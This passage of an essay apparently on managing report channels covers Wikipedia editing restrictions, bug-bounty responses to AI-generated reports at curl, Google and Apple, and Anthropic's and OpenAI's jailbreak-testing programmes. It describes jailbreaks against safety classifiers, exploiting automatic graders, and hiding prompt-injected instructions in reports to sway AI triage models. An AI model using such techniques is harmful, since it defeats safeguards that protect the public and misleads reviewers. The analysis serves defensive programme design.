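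Kudpung (2018), in *ACTRIAL wrap-up*, reports that soon after the trial ended, the people checking new articles saw a large increase in unsuitable pages and their backlog started to rise again. Editors then voted by 207 to 26 to make the rule permanent, and it returned on 26 April 2018. One opponent, an administrator called Espresso Addict, had checked a small sample of rejected drafts and found potentially good articles that reviewers had turned down over tone or formatting. She pointed out that any of Wikipedia's many editors could have fixed such problems in a published article, whereas a draft depended on its inexperienced author. The vote is good evidence that established editors found the rule useful, but much weaker evidence about the articles that never appeared, because people who had given up on writing one were unlikely to vote.

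### Review before publication

Some other editions of Wikipedia let everyone edit but hold back edits by people who are not yet trusted. Readers see the last approved version until a reviewer accepts the new one. People without accounts always have to wait. Registered editors can earn an exemption, which on German Wikipedia requires at least 300 edits.

Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, studied 17 editions that adopted this system. They expected fewer bad edits to reach readers, and they expected contributors to take more care if they knew somebody would check their work. They also thought people might contribute less if their edits did not appear at once, established editors might lose time to reviewing, and newcomers might be less likely to return.

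To test the effects on quality and participation, they compared monthly figures for the year before and the year after each edition introduced the system. They expressed each change in standard deviations of that edition's own monthly figures, so that German Wikipedia would not outweigh the smaller ones. As in Hill and Shaw's study, they counted an edit as bad if somebody reverted it. They also checked whether each of nearly two million newcomers, who had first edited within 90 days of the change, came back within 60 days.

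The number of bad edits that readers could see fell sharply, by 1.78 standard deviations for edits by people without accounts and by 1.27 overall. This drop is largely built into the system, because edits are hidden until they are approved. The share of bad edits among those submitted is more informative, and it did not clearly change. Contributors do not seem to have become more careful, so reviewers had no less to reject.

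The harm was smaller than expected. Newcomers came back slightly less often. Before the change, 67% of registered newcomers whose first edit was never published returned, and that rate fell by about 2% afterward. Neither total contributions nor contributions from people editing for the first time with an account clearly changed.

Edits by people without accounts did fall, by 0.63 standard deviations. Tran and colleagues report a p-value of 0.003 for this result, which passes the threshold of 0.00625 they had set to allow for running several tests. They give the result little weight because they mistakenly say it misses that threshold. They could also have missed smaller losses. They calculate that their method had an 80% chance of detecting an immediate change of 0.4 standard deviations, and it had a lower chance of detecting anything smaller.

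The averages also combine wikis with very different waits for review. When the paper was written, German Wikipedia had almost 20,000 people with the right to review edits, and the median wait for an edit by someone without an account was two hours. Russian Wikipedia had about 2,400 reviewers, and the median wait was more than 13 days.

The system did not become popular with other editions despite its good average results, and in 2017 the Wikimedia Foundation stopped installing it on new sites. To find out why, Tran, Take and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in restructuring community-based moderation*, examined old discussions and interviewed seven Wikipedia administrators and moderators. They conclude that a system can produce good average results and still conflict with a community's norms and the way its members work. The earlier study also mentions more practical complaints that the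 software was hard to configure, that reviewing took a lot of time, and that contributors were not told whether a reviewer had accepted their edit. Meanwhile, a growing number of Wikipedia editions now require accounts, which Hill and Shaw's evidence suggests is the more harmful choice.

### Why the results differ

| Rule | What newcomers could still do | Bad contributions | Good contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
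| Account for every edit (Hill and Shaw) | Nothing until they registered | Fell by 77% | Fell by 34% |
| Ten edits and four days to create an article (Warncke-Wang) | Edit articles and write drafts | Fewer unsuitable articles, some of them now drafts | Newcomers just as active, but few drafts published |
| Review before publication (Tran and colleagues) | Edit, but wait for approval | Far fewer visible | No clear change overall, but fewer edits by people without accounts |

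The account rule barred people without accounts from every kind of participation. Someone who spotted a spelling mistake had to register to fix it, which many people would not bother to do. The article trial did not restrict small contributions like this. A newcomer who wanted to create an article had probably planned to spend an hour or more on it, and could spend that time on a draft or an existing article instead. Review before publication let everyone submit, and it seems to have discouraged mainly those who had invested least in the site.

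However, a restriction can look harmless when contributors have another way to submit. If Warncke-Wang had measured only registrations and edits, the article trial would have seemed to do almost no harm. The harm appears in the growing queue of drafts and the small share that reviewers published. Hill and Shaw's wikis had no separate queue, so the lost contributions showed up directly as fewer edits.

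The rules also dealt with different problems. Before the change, only about 7% of edits on Hill and Shaw's typical wiki were bad, and anyone could undo one in seconds. Large sites such as English Wikipedia also have programs that remove much of the vandalism automatically. A new article takes longer to judge, because someone has to decide whether its subject belongs in an encyclopedia and whether the sources support it. If most new articles are also unsuitable, reviewers can spend much of their time on pages that nobody will keep. One can therefore agree with Hill and Shaw that most wikis should let people edit without accounts and still think English Wikipedia was right to restrict new articles.

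### What carries over to AI safety reports

The account rule in Hill and Shaw's study let through 66% of good edits and 23% of bad ones, close to the 70% of valid reports and 20% of invalid ones that the restriction in the earlier example let through. But over 90% of the wiki edits were good, while only 5% or 15% of the reports in the example are valid. Suppose a channel receives 100 reports, 15 of them valid, and an account rule has the same effect as on the wikis. It would stop about five valid reports and 65 invalid ones, whereas most of the edits the wikis lost were good.

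Each invalid report also takes far more time to deal with than a bad edit. If a reviewer needs three hours to refute one, as in the example, stopping 65 of them saves almost 200 hours, or nearly 40 hours for every valid report lost. Hill and Shaw accept that a restriction could be worthwhile if each bad contribution did enough damage. Their finding that most deterred edits were good is therefore a poor argument against restricting a channel full of invalid reports. It is more relevant, and more worrying, that they found a small obstacle can deter a third of the good contributions.

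Lost reports are worrying because they may leave no trace. If a reader decides not to register to fix a spelling mistake, the next reader can still see it. But a flaw in an AI system may appear only under an unusual combination of instructions, and the one person who came across it may not try again to report it. The developer then doesn't learn of the flaw until it causes an incident. Someone else may find it first, but that person could be an attacker.

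The loss would also be hard to see in the channel's statistics. Hill and Shaw could detect a fall of a third because they had data from 136 wikis, with hundreds of edits a week on a typical one. A channel that receives five valid reports a month would average between three and four after a fall of that size, and ordinary chance produces bigger swings. If reports arrive independently, the operator would need nearly a year of data on each side of the change before the expected difference reached two standard errors. By then, new models and new ways of writing reports would probably have changed the figures anyway.

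Requiring an account might also work worse for AI reports than it did for wikis. Anyone could have got around the wikis' rule by registering under a false name, but three-quarters of the bad edits disappeared, presumably because most vandals acted on a whim. People who send machine-written reports in the hope of a bounty have a stronger motive and can easily open new accounts. The closest match to a casual wiki editor is an ordinary user who has just seen a chatbot give dangerous advice and would spend two minutes reporting it. In an unpaid channel meant for such users, requiring an account could deter many of them but few spammers.

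The fall in activity among registered editors is harder to apply to AI safety reports. Wiki editors see and build on each other's work, whereas security researchers usually report privately, and others may learn of a flaw only after the developer has fixed it. Turning away one researcher is therefore unlikely to make another less active. A public collection of incidents is closer to a wiki, since one person's account of a chatbot giving harmful medical advice may lead someone else to recognise and report a similar case. No study described here tests whether restrictions on such a collection would reduce reporting by people who can still submit, so an operator should treat that as possible but leave it out of the estimated losses.

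Review before publication matters most for public databases, because the public can't see false reports sent through a private channel. The AI Incident Database's editors already review submissions before publishing them, and the 17 Wikipedias offer some reassurance that people will keep contributing under that rule. With too few reviewers, however, submissions could face delays like those on the Russian Wikipedia. Neither lesson helps if the established editors are the problem, as they were when a group took over the Croatian Wikipedia.

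A report in a company's private queue is as hidden as a Wikipedia draft. Often only its author can improve it, and the author may not be able to. Uzonyi could not check his evidence against OpenAI's records, just as a newcomer to Wikipedia may not know which references a reviewer wants. The medical article's author succeeded by finding a reviewer who knew the subject, and a researcher reporting an unfamiliar kind of AI flaw may need such a reviewer too.

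If an operator restricts a channel, the article trial suggests limiting the function that causes the trouble and keeping another way to submit, as Node.js does for newcomers. An AI developer might limit who can submit to a paid bounty but keep a simple form for reporting harmful behaviour open to everyone. The form would need its own reviewers, since some of the reports excluded from the bounty would arrive there instead. The operator should also count how many valid reports from the form reach someone who can fix the flaw, because many people could keep using the form even if nobody acts on their reports.

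## Choose a restriction: rewards, proof, caps, reputation or fees

An operator who decides to restrict a channel can require an account, a rule that reduced good edits by a third on the wikis Hill and Shaw studied. The operator can also stop paying for reports, demand proof, cap the number of reports per person, admit only people with a good record, charge a fee, or have an AI model sort the queue. Software companies and projects have tried most of these since 2025 in response to a surge in machine-written reports.

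### curl stops paying

From April 2019, curl ran a bug bounty on HackerOne. The bounty led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards. For years, a little over 15% of submissions described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 that share fell below 5%, according to Stenberg.

The project tried milder measures first. In May 2025 Stenberg announced, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduces, that everyone reporting through HackerOne would have to say whether they had used AI, and that anyone who sent "AI slop", meaning worthless machine-made reports, would be banned instantly. By July, *Death by a thousand slops* put AI slop at about 20% of the year's submissions and genuine vulnerabilities at about 5%. Roughly three-quarters were neither, so even a perfect detector of obvious slop would have left most of the invalid reports in the queue.

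Stenberg also wrote in May that curl had never received a valid report made with AI's help. But in August a Google team using an AI agent reported a real vulnerability, and by the autumn two researchers with AI-powered code analysers had sent Stenberg over 400 possible issues. The first list alone led to about 50 fixes. A ban on AI would have excluded these reports.

Curl stopped paying bounties for reports on 31 January 2026. Stenberg hoped this would remove the incentive to submit made-up claims. He also moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, which hosts curl's code, partly to make the change obvious. Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, told The Stack that a programme could limit AI-generated reports without ending its bounty. He conceded that open-source projects might find this harder because of their open principles and limited resources.

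Submissions then fell. In the 12 February issue of *Daniel's week*, Stenberg (2026) thought it too early to say whether the drop would last, and some slop had already reached the new inbox. The curl team likes to publish every report once it has dealt with it, including the invalid ones, but GitHub offered no way to disclose invalid reports, label slop or discuss a report without its sender. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg called the move to GitHub a mistake, and on 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards.

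By late April curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, and 15–16% of them described real vulnerabilities, at least as large a share as before the flood. Almost all the senders used AI. In late May, *The pressure* counted twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, already a record for the project. Stenberg (2026) put the number at eighteen in the 12 June issue of *Daniel's week*. In the autumn he wrote that slop had practically disappeared since the spring.

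### Did ending the bounty work?

The number of reports doubled while curl paid no bounty, and some people still reported real flaws. By mid-November curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, according to Stenberg, almost as many as the bounty had produced in nearly seven years. A less famous project might get fewer valid reports without a bounty. Curl runs on billions of devices, so finding a flaw in it brings some prestige, and AI companies have reason to try their tools on it.

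It is much less certain that ending payment got rid of the slop, because payment, platform and the quality of AI tools all changed within weeks of each other. The best evidence that it helped is the drop in February, but reporters also had to find a new place to submit reports that month, which may have put off the less committed. The slop did not return when curl went back to HackerOne in March, which suggests that GitHub had not kept it away, although AI tools had also improved by then.

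Better tools could explain the improvement even if curl's rules had no effect. When Stenberg ran an informal poll in April, people from 27 other projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, said they saw the same trend. Liu and colleagues' study of 101 projects also found that reports involving AI were becoming more accurate. People who had noticed a change were probably more likely to answer the poll, but curl's decision to stop paying is unlikely to have improved reports to so many other projects.

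Payment cannot fully explain the original surge in reports either. HackerOne shared figures with curl for other open-source programmes that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails. Over the four quarters in which curl's volume rose sharply, theirs stayed mostly flat or fell slightly. Stenberg still suspects that money was a big part of it. He may be right if the money attracted people mainly in combination with curl's fame. Quality can also fall while volume stays flat, and Node.js complained of a growing number of poor reports.

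### Google asks for proof

Google's Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program pays people who report flaws in software the company releases publicly, such as the programming language Go. In March 2026, Google reported a "massive surge in AI-generated reports" (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*). Some contained invented explanations of how an attacker could trigger a flaw, while others identified real mistakes in code that never runs.

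Google dropped some of its lower rewards and began to require stronger proof for certain tiers of report. For example, a sender could reproduce the flaw in OSS-Fuzz, an automated testing service for open-source software, or supply a patch that the project had already accepted. In the sentence quoted by CSO Online (2026), Google asks only for better proof, which an AI-written report could provide, though CSO Online described the change as a refusal of AI-generated submissions.

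Google also cut the standard rewards for its Chrome browser and, as SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports, raised the top reward for one very difficult attack on its Pixel phones to $1.5 million. In the announcement quoted in Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, Google said AI had made it much easier to explain a bug's cause and suggest a fix. Google still expected total payouts to rise from the record $17.1 million of 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). This seems a sensible response when AI makes only part of the work easier, because the operator can pay less for that part without abandoning rewards.

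The stricter rules did not keep submissions down for long. On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the open-source programme. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes Google as saying that automated submissions had risen significantly and that "the vast majority" were not valid. Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. People can still report supply-chain flaws, which let an attacker tamper with software before it reaches users. They can also submit some flaws through the Google Cloud programme, or earn money for security improvements through the Patch Rewards Program. Since the March rule covered only certain tiers, the suspension is weak evidence against requiring proof.

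Google was overwhelmed by invalid reports at a time when curl had almost stopped seeing slop. One possible reason for the difference is that Google still paid for reports and curl did not. The two may also count invalid reports differently. About 43% of the reports curl received in 2026 before November described an ordinary bug with no security impact. A programme that counted only vulnerabilities as valid could call more than 80% of curl's reports invalid, although most of them pointed to something worth fixing.

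### Apple caps open reports

Since June 2026, Apple has capped how many new bug reports a researcher can have open at once, and a 30-day waiting period also applies, according to *Apple begrenzt Bugreports* (Chris, 2026), which draws on a Financial Times article. Apple confirmed the cap to the newspaper and said researchers could ask for a higher quota at any time.

The best-known complaint comes from Bynario, an Italian security start-up that says it used ChatGPT to find more than 50 possible flaws in macOS within three weeks. Leong (2026) reports in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* that one of them, in the Screen Sharing feature, could give an attacker full control of a Mac and might fetch $100,000 to $200,000 on the black market. When Bynario tried to report it, Apple's system blocked the submission because the firm had reached its limit.

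If Bynario's account is right, the cap kept the exploit report out of the queue, so no reviewer overlooked it among false ones. The headline of TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026), which says the exploit "got lost in the noise", is therefore misleading. The cap may still have been reasonable, since Bynario's 50 flaws were only possible ones and Chris does not mention whether the firm asked for a higher quota.

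A cap on open reports has another weakness: it becomes stricter as the backlog grows, even if the operator never changes the number. This follows from the relation between arrivals and waiting time in the queue model. Suppose a researcher with 50 findings may have 10 reports open at once, and each stays open for four weeks. The researcher can submit 10 immediately and 10 more every four weeks, so the last ones go in after 16 weeks. If the operator falls behind and each report takes eight weeks, the last ones go in after 32.

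Researchers can reduce the damage by sending their worst finding first, but they may not know which one that is, or may find it last. An operator could instead reserve one place per researcher for an urgent report, and take it away from anyone who uses it for trivial ones. This would have let Bynario report the Screen Sharing flaw without opening the channel to the other 50.

### Whom each restriction stops

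The table compares the six restrictions. The last column lists the likely responses of senders who want to get through anyway.

| Restriction | Stops | Wrongly stops | How senders can adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | People who send guesses for money | Professionals who live on bounties | Move to programmes that pay, or report for the credit |
| Required proof | Invented flaws | People who notice a real problem but cannot reproduce it | Have AI write a demonstration |
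| Cap on open reports | Bulk senders | Researchers with many real findings | Open more accounts, or put several findings in one report |
| Reputation threshold | New accounts and people with poor records | Skilled newcomers | Build a record on easier programmes |
| Fee or deposit | People who send many guesses | Volunteers and people who cannot easily pay | Reverse the card payment |
| AI-assisted triage | Duplicates and claims that the code contradicts | Valid reports of an unfamiliar kind | Rewrite a report until a similar model accepts it |

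AI has made proof easier to provide. Writing a demonstration used to be a difficult part of a researcher's job, but Stenberg says it now takes a prompt or two. Requiring a demonstration still works against invented flaws, but it doesn't establish that a flaw matters. For example, the flaw may be in code that no attacker can reach.

Some kinds of proof also create work for other people. If Google accepts a merged patch as proof, the project's maintainers have to review the patch before Google's staff see the report. Automatic checks avoid this problem. Stenberg says curl has had no flood of bad code changes, because a proposed change must pass about 200 automated test jobs before anybody needs to look at it. An AI developer could have software rerun a submitted prompt several times and record how often the model misbehaves. Somebody would still have to judge whether the answers are dangerous.

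The effect of a reputation threshold depends heavily on which records count. Stenberg writes that most of curl's reports come from people who have never sent the project anything before, so a threshold that counted only their history with curl would exclude most senders. HackerOne's signal, which Node.js uses, includes a person's reports to other programmes and so excludes fewer people. However, a good signal does not guarantee a valid report. In December 2023 a user with a decent record on HackerOne sent curl a neat report, with a proposed fix, of a memory error that did not exist. Stenberg read the code three times and asked several rounds of questions before closing the case that afternoon.

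A good record is probably more useful for deciding how much someone may send than whether they may send anything. An operator could let newcomers have two reports open at a time and raise the limit after each valid one. A newcomer with one important finding could then report it immediately, while someone with hundreds of bad guesses could have only two open at a time unless they opened more accounts.

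### The argument over fees

Stenberg wrote in May 2025 that curl would charge the senders of slop for the wasted time if it could. By January 2026 he preferred dropping the bounty to charging a fee. He argued that charging people in many countries is complicated, and that disputes over refunds and reversed card payments would add work. A fee would also stop some people with legitimate findings. He did not rule out introducing one later.

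His practical objections are good ones for a small volunteer project but weaker for a company that already pays researchers around the world. The case for a refundable deposit is that it takes money from people who submit invalid reports, while dropping the bounty takes it from people who submit valid ones. In Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags' model, deductions for invalid reports are also the better choice when some researchers check their findings better than others.

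A small deposit would not pay for the reviewing, though. If one report in 20 is valid and each takes three hours to review, a $20 deposit would bring in $380 from the 19 invalid reports, which would take 57 hours. At $100 an hour, reviewing them would cost $5,700, so the deposit would have to be $300 to cover it. Even a researcher who is 90% sure of a finding would then expect to lose $30 on average, and few volunteers would risk it. The deposit has to work by discouraging bad reports, because it cannot realistically fund their review.

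The operator would also have to decide what counts as a valid report. If curl returned deposits only for confirmed vulnerabilities, the 43% of senders who reported an ordinary bug would lose their money for pointing out a real mistake. If it returned them for any bug, people could get their money back by reporting trivial ones. The second rule seems better to me because it doesn't punish people for helping, but it would do little to reduce the number of reports. I would not use either rule for an unpaid form on which the public reports harmful AI behaviour.

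### AI-assisted triage

Apple uses AI to sort reports, but people check each one before the company confirms it. More projects may soon do the same. daily.dev's *stop using ai to submit bug reports says google* mentions $12.5 million in funding from Google, Anthropic, AWS, Microsoft and OpenAI for tools that help open-source maintainers process AI-generated submissions.

Two scans of curl give some idea of how well AI models judge security flaws. In May 2026 a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work the curl team agreed with one. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. In November Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source code, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, most of them low in severity. The team's verdicts were:

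| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| The reverse of the truth | 1 |

In the last case, the suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to fix. Still, 41 of the 45 findings identified a real problem, so the scanner was good at finding mistakes but poor at identifying which ones threatened security. The curl team had also recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, which makes the scanner's results look somewhat worse.

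If a triage model exaggerated in the same way, it would let nearly everything through and save reviewers little time. An operator could set it to reject more, but neither scan measured how often a model dismisses a real vulnerability, which is the more dangerous error in triage. If a channel received 80 valid reports a year, about as many as curl confirmed in 2026, and the model wrongly closed 5% of them, the channel would lose four, possibly including the most serious.

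Senders can also run a similar model and revise a report until it passes. Some might hide instructions to the model in the report, using the prompt injection technique that PromptArmor described. It is therefore safer if the model groups duplicates, runs demonstrations and suggests an order, but only a person can close reports. A wrong suggestion then delays a valid report but does not lose it, provided reviewers eventually reach the bottom of the queue.

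### When most of the reports are right

By October 2026 curl was receiving few invented reports, yet Stenberg described its main maintainers as overloaded and close to their limit. A better filter would not have helped much. Of the 415 reports curl had received under its bounty by January 2024, 15% were vulnerabilities, 19% were ordinary bugs and 66% were neither. In 2026 the share of vulnerabilities was again about 15%, but 43% were ordinary bugs, leaving about 42% that were neither. A perfect filter would have removed two-thirds of the earlier reports but only about two-fifths of the recent ones.

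A perfect filter would save an even smaller share of the work, because valid reports take longer. For each vulnerability, somebody has to write a patch, find when the mistake entered the code, and explain the danger to users. Suppose a worthless report takes three hours, an ordinary bug six and a vulnerability 15. In 100 reports with the 2026 mix, the worthless ones would take 126 of 609 hours, so the filter would save about a fifth of the time.

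The curl project's most drastic response was to stop accepting reports from 1 July until 3 August, except from customers with paid support contracts (Stenberg, 2026, *curl summer of bliss*). Stenberg (2026, *What the bliss taught us*) later called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers felt relieved within days and returned to work they had neglected. Stenberg did not yet know whether attackers had benefited, but he thought it unlikely.

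The pause gave the maintainers a rest but did not reduce the number of flaws. According to Stenberg, the 14 October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities. One was curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023, which an Anthropic researcher found with OSS Scanner and reported on 15 September. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the release forward. If the researcher had found it in early July, the report would have had to wait weeks. An operator who pauses a channel should therefore keep an emergency route open, and not only for paying customers.

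Since 26 October curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly on GitHub, where anyone can help assess and fix them, and to keep only more serious ones private. Stenberg says the team could quickly place over 90% of past submissions below high severity, so this opens most of the work to volunteers. But each report still takes as much effort, and attackers learn of the flaws earlier. AI developers would gain less from copying this, because outsiders can't help fix a model that only the company can change, and a public report of a working jailbreak would help people misuse the model before it is fixed.

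Developers can more easily copy what curl asks of people who send reports. Stenberg asks for a short explanation in the sender's own words, a demonstration, the earliest affected version and, if possible, a patch, since even an imperfect one saves the team time. He also asks people with several findings to check how the team wants to receive them. These requests move work from the maintainers to the senders, who vastly outnumber them, and a project can still accept reports from people who cannot meet every request.

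An operator can also look for flaws before outsiders report them. Stenberg expected that other people with AI tools would otherwise have found and separately reported the 45 issues from OSS Scanner. Because they arrived together, he could enter them into curl's tracker over several days. But searching helps only if someone has time to fix the flaws, and 11 of the bugs were still unfixed almost two weeks later. Google may have the same problem on a larger scale. The developers of GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, say that Google is "completely overwhelmed" by vulnerabilities that AI finds inside and outside the company, and that this affects how it delivers Android fixes.

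Hiring more people to make repairs would help most directly, but somebody has to pay them. No company responded to curl's July pause by buying a support contract, even though that was the only way to get a report handled that month. Apple and Google can afford to hire more engineers, so they have less excuse for turning away valid reports. Before adding another filter, an operator should check how reviewers spend their time. A restriction may help if they mostly refute false claims. If they mostly repair real flaws, the money should go towards more repairs.

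## Decide who may test models for dangerous capabilities

Even a developer with enough reviewers to handle spam may want to choose who tests its models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, because valid reports of these capabilities are themselves dangerous. Before the developer sees either, a successful tester has a prompt that gets past the safeguards and an answer that might help a criminal.

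### When a correct finding is dangerous

Once curl has fixed a vulnerability and its users have updated, the report describing it does little harm. AI developers can sometimes block a jailbreak too, but they can't take back the answers it has already produced. Test questions also carry some risk, because attackers can learn from a realistic question what they need to find out. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a test of Anthropic's safeguards using questions chosen to be non-hazardous in themselves. The paper also advises developers to ask what a real attacker would need to know. It is hard to write questions that reflect an attacker's needs without being hazardous, so safer tests are often less realistic.

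Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks combines four scores: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easily attackers can get hold of it. A technique that is already public gets the top score on the last measure, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity rating. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but it leaves out the benefits of publication, such as other developers learning to block the same technique.

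Danger alone does not settle who should be allowed to test. Suppose a developer admits one more tester, who finds a serious jailbreak. Let r be the chance that an attacker would otherwise have found and used it, x the chance that the developer can fix it first, and q the chance that the tester leaks or misuses it. If an attack and a leak would do the same harm, H, the finding prevents xrH of expected harm and causes qH. Admitting the tester reduces harm if:

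xr > q

If r is 20% and the developer has a 50% chance of fixing the jailbreak (x), it should admit testers as long as fewer than one in ten would leak such a finding. If x is only 5%, the limit falls to one in a hundred. The harm from an attack, H, cancels out, so a frightening subject is not enough to justify vetting. Vetting makes more sense when the flaw is hard to fix, or when a leak would do more harm than a single attack because many people could use the jailbreak. Vetting also takes staff time, which is worth spending only if H is large.

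q should include only leaks that the programme causes. Anyone who can buy access to a model can already try to jailbreak it, so vetting protects the public mainly when testers get something other users lack, such as an unreleased model, a version without safeguards, or a grader that shows how close their attempts came to succeeding.

### Anthropic's invited test

Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that in August 2024 no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, though Anthropic already had an invite-only bounty for safety problems in its released models. That month Anthropic announced a test of safeguards it had not yet deployed, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The safeguards were classifiers, AI models that check users' questions and Claude's answers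 and block anything that looks harmful.

About 800 people applied. Anthropic invited 405 of them based on their available time, their experience of red-teaming and their "demonstrated ethical judgment". Those invited included professors, professional testers and motivated newcomers. Only 183 became active, which Sharma and colleagues define as sending at least 15 queries and being blocked at least three times. An operator who needs 200 testers may therefore have to invite twice as many.

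The testers tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An AI grader compared each answer with what a model without safeguards would say, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as well. For most of the programme, testers could submit a set of answers, learn which ones had passed, and try once more. They spent over 3,000 hours on these attempts in two months. The central estimate is 4,720 hours, though it relies partly on the testers' own reports of their time.

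None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. When the graders required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five. One report had seemed to succeed completely, but Anthropic traced this to an installation mistake that let some text through after the classifiers had detected a problem. The finding was still useful because the same mistake in a public product would have weakened its safeguards. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports mostly exploited the grading rather than the classifiers, so an operator should test the grader before offering money for high scores.

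### The open week

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a later version of the classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, over 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. The same number of people passed the first of the eight levels, so the participant count probably leaves out those who tried and failed to pass it.

Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days. On the third day Anthropic offered prizes of $10,000 for clearing them and $20,000 for doing so with a universal jailbreak. Four participants succeeded on the last two days. One of them, a team of two, used a universal jailbreak, another's jailbreak was borderline, and the other two did not meet the contest's definition of universal. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, written by the company that helped run the event, gives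 the same results.

| | Invited test | Open week |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 405 invited, 183 active | 339 |
| Time spent | Over 3,000 hours in two months | About 3,700 hours in a week |
| Questions | Ten, on several kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% refused | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Feedback | Which answers passed, then one retry | Automatic, with repeated attempts |
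| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

These results do not show that open testing works better. The invited testers faced a stricter version that was harder to beat but impractical to use, because it refused almost half of Claude's ordinary traffic. They were also given different questions, and difficulty varied widely between questions. In the invited test, over 30 reports answered the easiest question but only four answered the hardest.

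Participants in the open week also learned quickly from the grader whether an answer was detailed enough. A criminal would have to follow the instructions to find that out. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in a real product it could investigate suspicious users and block a new technique.

Chance could explain the difference even if the two tests had been identical. If testers find a universal jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average, they have a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours.

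The figures are better evidence about speed and cost. The open week produced nearly 80% of the testing hours in the central estimate for the invited programme, in about an eighth of the time. Anthropic paid roughly $15 per hour of testing in the open week and $20 in the invited programme. Both are far below the $100 assumed earlier for an hour of staff time, although neither includes the cost of running the test.

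Automatic grading made it possible to handle 300,000 chats. The grader was another Claude model, which checked for overlap between a participant's answer and one from a model without safeguards. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall, and 10% on one question. Anthropic estimated that running the grader again would have changed 0.26% of all results. Most people affected by a refusal resubmitted, and staff regraded the two participants who had stopped one level short of the end. With automatic grading, people had to judge only the few difficult cases, such as whether a jailbreak was universal.

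The feedback that saves reviewers' time also helps attackers improve their prompts. A developer could reduce this problem by releasing results once a day or limiting the number of graded attempts.

The open week was also less dangerous than its subject suggests, because someone who beat the classifiers gained little. The public could already use essentially the same model without classifiers, which gave harmful answers to 86% of the jailbreak prompts in Anthropic's automated tests. This reasoning would not apply to a much more capable model whose classifiers are the main thing keeping dangerous answers from the public.

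A developer could still hold an open contest for such a model by having the classifiers block a harmless subject. Anthropic says its method can be adapted to any topic, and gives mustard recipes as an example of what the classifiers should allow. For the contest, it could block those recipes and invite anyone to extract one. This would test the classifiers but not the model's own training, which makes it reluctant to discuss weapons but not mustard. It would still show which kinds of attack get past the classifiers, and Anthropic could publish the winning answer.

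Anthropic later tested a new generation of classifiers for 1,700 hours. In 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. These results are encouraging, but the open week involved more than twice as many hours, and its first five days had also gone well.

### The rules at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI separates dangerous findings from other safety problems. Some jailbreaks excluded from its public Safety Bug Bounty are trivial, such as those that produce rude language or facts anyone can find with a search engine. For serious harms, OpenAI periodically runs private campaigns and invites researchers to apply.

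The largest of these is about biology. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got answers to five safety questions from a new chat without setting off the moderation system. OpenAI invited testers from a list it trusted and also considered new applicants. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants fill in a short form with their name, affiliation and relevant experience. Everyone accepted must sign a confidentiality agreement, which under the April rules covered prompts, answers, findings and communications with OpenAI.

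Applicants whom OpenAI rejects from its private testing programme can still try to jailbreak ChatGPT, but they have not signed the confidentiality agreement. If they succeed, the agreement does not stop them from posting the prompt online, and the programme gives them no reason to report it instead. OpenAI could admit anyone who signs, at least for tests on products that are already public. It would need more reviewers or an automatic grader, but more of the people who find jailbreaks would have promised to keep them confidential.

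Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks from its public bounty, which covers its infrastructure and code, and its rules tell people to report them by email instead. It has a separate invite-only programme for universal jailbreaks. In May 2025, it offered up to $25,000 for breaking unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). When that test ended, it moved the participants to a new one for Claude Opus 4 and kept applications open. It also began to accept reports of universal jailbreaks related to biological weapons that people had seen on social media or other public sites. This is a good addition, because people can report a dangerous post even if they couldn't write a jailbreak themselves.

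Anthropic said it used invitations so that it could give testers timely feedback. This is a limit on reviewers' time, which software projects also cite when they restrict bug reports. An operator should say whether it restricts testing because reviewers' time is limited or because the findings could be dangerous, since the remedies are different. More reviewers or an automatic grader would solve a shortage of feedback, but neither would reduce the risk of a stranger misusing a dangerous finding.

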